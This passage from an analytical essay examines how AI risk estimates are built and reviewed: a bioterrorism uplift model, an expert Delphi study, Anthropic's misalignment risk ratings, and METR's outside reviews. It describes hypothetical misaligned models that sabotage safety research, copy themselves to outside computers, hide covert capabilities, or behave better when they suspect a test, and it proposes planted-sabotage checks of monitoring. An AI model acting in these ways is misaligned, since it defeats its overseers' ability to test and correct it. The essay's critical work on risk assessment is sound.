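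*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses an explicit model of attackers who act alone. It assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that it also helps attackers plan. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing the added deaths by the increase in probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

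Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave similar median estimates. They had seen the model's answer, so their estimates support it less than independent ones would have. However, the model identifies something researchers can measure, which is how many more people can do the laboratory work with AI than without it.

A randomised trial by the organisation Active Site in mid-2025 tested how access to language models affected laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that superforecasters predicted the results better than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a large outbreak in 2028. Their estimates also moved closer together, but they had seen each other's forecasts too, so the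 trial results may not fully explain the change.

The forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the risk of an outbreak would double. That would make sense if about a quarter of the risk came from attackers whose success depended directly on laboratory skill, because 0.75 + (0.25 × 5) = 2. An assessor could ask the forecasters whether they reasoned this way, and what made up the rest of the risk.

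### What a 5% chance means without a model

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* covers far more risks in much less detail. It reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. For each risk, the experts divided 100% probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if organisations carried on as usual. With cost-effective precautions, five were still above 10% and all 24 were above 5%.

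The definition of catastrophe accounts for some of this. It includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or the collapse of privacy or democratic norms. Carlsmith puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion, so one storm that destructive would meet the damage threshold. Someone who reads "a 10% chance of catastrophe" and imagines a million deaths may have misunderstood the experts.

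The method may also have raised the figures. An expert who had no idea what would happen and divided the 100% evenly would give catastrophe 20%. The published probabilities are also ordinary averages, which a few very high answers can pull up.

It is also unclear how the risks combine. If 18 risks each have a 10% chance and are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 85%. If the same event would trigger them all, the chance is 10%. Anyone building a model would have to specify which risks share causes. For example, the study lists competition between developers and dangerous AI abilities as separate risks, but competition could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

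The results are more useful for showing what worries the experts most. They rated dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyber attacks, the centralisation of power, and false information as the most severe risks. The short time frame also makes the probabilities partly testable. If eighteen risks each have a 10% chance of reaching catastrophe by the end of 2030, the expected number that do is 1.8, whether or not the risks are independent. If none does, the experts were probably too pessimistic, unless precautions prevented the harm or the risks share a cause that happened not to arise.

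### How a developer argues that the risk is low

AI developers mostly present their arguments about risk in prose. Some publish risk reports, in which they describe the dangers of their models and explain why they consider those dangers acceptable. A related document is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The EU's code accepts verbal ratings of risk, and Anthropic's reports use them.

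Anthropic's April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August. Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The rating was still "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). These ratings show that Anthropic became more worried in August, but not whether its estimate of the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

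The argument behind the August rating is more structured than the single word suggests. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a blog post about it, explains that Anthropic considered eight ways in which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. It could sabotage safety research, for example, or copy itself to outside computers. Anthropic then divided misalignment into three types and broke the risk from each into factors that multiply together, roughly as follows:

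| Type of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm it would lead to | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and present only in some situations | Low, for the first two factors together | | Low |

This has the structure of a model but no numbers, so nobody can multiply the factors. Two "low" factors give a combined probability of one in 100 if "low" means one in ten, but one in 10,000 if it means one in 100.

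Several of the ratings also depend on one claim in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deceive or evade its checks. If the models did have them, testing could miss the misalignment and monitoring could miss the harm, just as one power cut could stop both of the hospital's pumps. Suppose testing and monitoring each fail 10% of the time if the claim is true, and 80% of the time if it is false. Multiplying 10% by 10% gives a 1% chance that both fail. But with a 5% chance that the claim is false, the probability that both fail is (0.95 × 0.01) + (0.05 × 0.64), or about 4%.

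Much of the evidence for the claim is that Anthropic looked for covert misalignment and did not find it. This is more reassuring if the search was likely to find any misalignment that existed. Suppose the chance of severe misalignment was 10% before testing. If the tests would detect it 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1%. If they would detect it only 30% of the time, a clean result lowers it to about 7%.

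A model that recognises a test might behave better during it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that awareness of being tested appeared to influence Claude Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of Anthropic's automated audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimated how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether the tests are more like the 90% case or the 30% case. Anthropic does list covert capabilities and awareness of tests among the main limitations of its August argument.

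Anthropic also claims that its eight pathways are sufficient. According to the blog post, the main support for this is that the company thought hard and could not come up with any others. The 1975 reactor study said something similar about its list of accidents, and later analysts found important gaps in that list.

### What an outside reviewer could check

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) shows how much of a narrative an outsider can verify. One section argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the argument with access to some unpublished material. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reached different verdicts on different parts of it:

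| Anthropic's claim | Support that Anthropic gave | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating AI research | Mainly a survey of 16 employees | Agreed, but relied on outside evidence |
| Automation of AI research is an early sign of automation in other dangerous fields | No explicit argument | Probably right, but METR did not investigate it in depth |
| If the model can't fully automate research, the risk is low | Reasoning | Uncertain, because AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it |
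| The risk of a catastrophe is very low | The claims above | Agreed, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate |

The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result as 16 who put it at 0.1%, so the survey could not support a rating of "very low".

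Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees surveyed thought the model met the threshold. Five had first given a different answer, and Anthropic followed up with them, but it told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR thought the survey's wording might have encouraged low answers, and recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people give any percentage.

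METR could check the survey's questions and compare the claim about Opus 4.6 with its own tests and with months of public use. It received only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it could not fully rule out that employees had felt pressure to change their answers. No test of one model could show that AI research would be automated before research in biology or cyber attacks.

Some claims about safeguards are much easier to check, given access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in August, when it also downgraded a safety verdict from February. An auditor with the right logs could have found out whether the filters were on without any theory of how AI might cause a catastrophe.

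Outsiders have since gained more access, but this has not always helped their readers. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses the August misalignment argument using only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked or cut the review, but it made no cuts.

METR then received extensive private data on AI research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping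 competitors. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgment of what that evidence showed. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because METR thought much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Comparing companies could also help. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside AI developers. An outsider who asks four companies the same questions can notice when one leaves out evidence that the others collect.

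### Making a narrative testable

A developer can make its argument easier to test without a complete model of how AI could escape control. It can list its premises, choose indicators that outsiders can observe, give a range of probabilities and say in advance what would change its mind. Anthropic's February report promised a more comprehensive assessment if the company became less confident "for any reason" that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, but it left Anthropic to decide when its confidence had fallen.

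An invented developer could commit itself more firmly:

> We think there is a 0.2–2% chance that our model will sabotage our safety research in the next six months without our noticing for more than a month. We assume the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects it is being tested, and that our monitoring catches 95% of sabotage attempts. An outside team will plant 60 attempts in ordinary work each month. If we miss more than six of them, or find one real attempt, we will raise our estimate to 2–10% and stop using the model for safety research until we understand why.

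The trigger of six is a compromise. If the monitoring really catches 95% of attempts, there is only about a 3% chance that it will miss more than six out of 60 and raise a false alarm. If it catches only 80%, there is a 97% chance that it will miss more than six and the developer will have to act.

The planted attempts test only whether monitoring catches the kinds of sabotage that the outside team thought of, and a real model might try something else. They also do not show whether the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Researchers could check that by giving it the same task with and without signs of a test and comparing the results. The range of 0.2–2% is still a judgment, and six months without an incident would hardly show whether it was right. But outsiders could check each month whether the developer had met its own conditions.

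Indicators could also make the wider dispute about losing control of AI more productive. A warning sign that both optimists and pessimists expect won't help to decide between them. Carlsmith, for example, expected a good number of minor incidents before any disaster, so a minor incident would not by itself be strong evidence for or against his estimate. The two sides would have to find a question on which their predictions differ, such as whether developers can remove a model's tendency to deceive without it returning in the next, more capable version. They could then agree, before anyone knows the answer, how far it should move their estimates.
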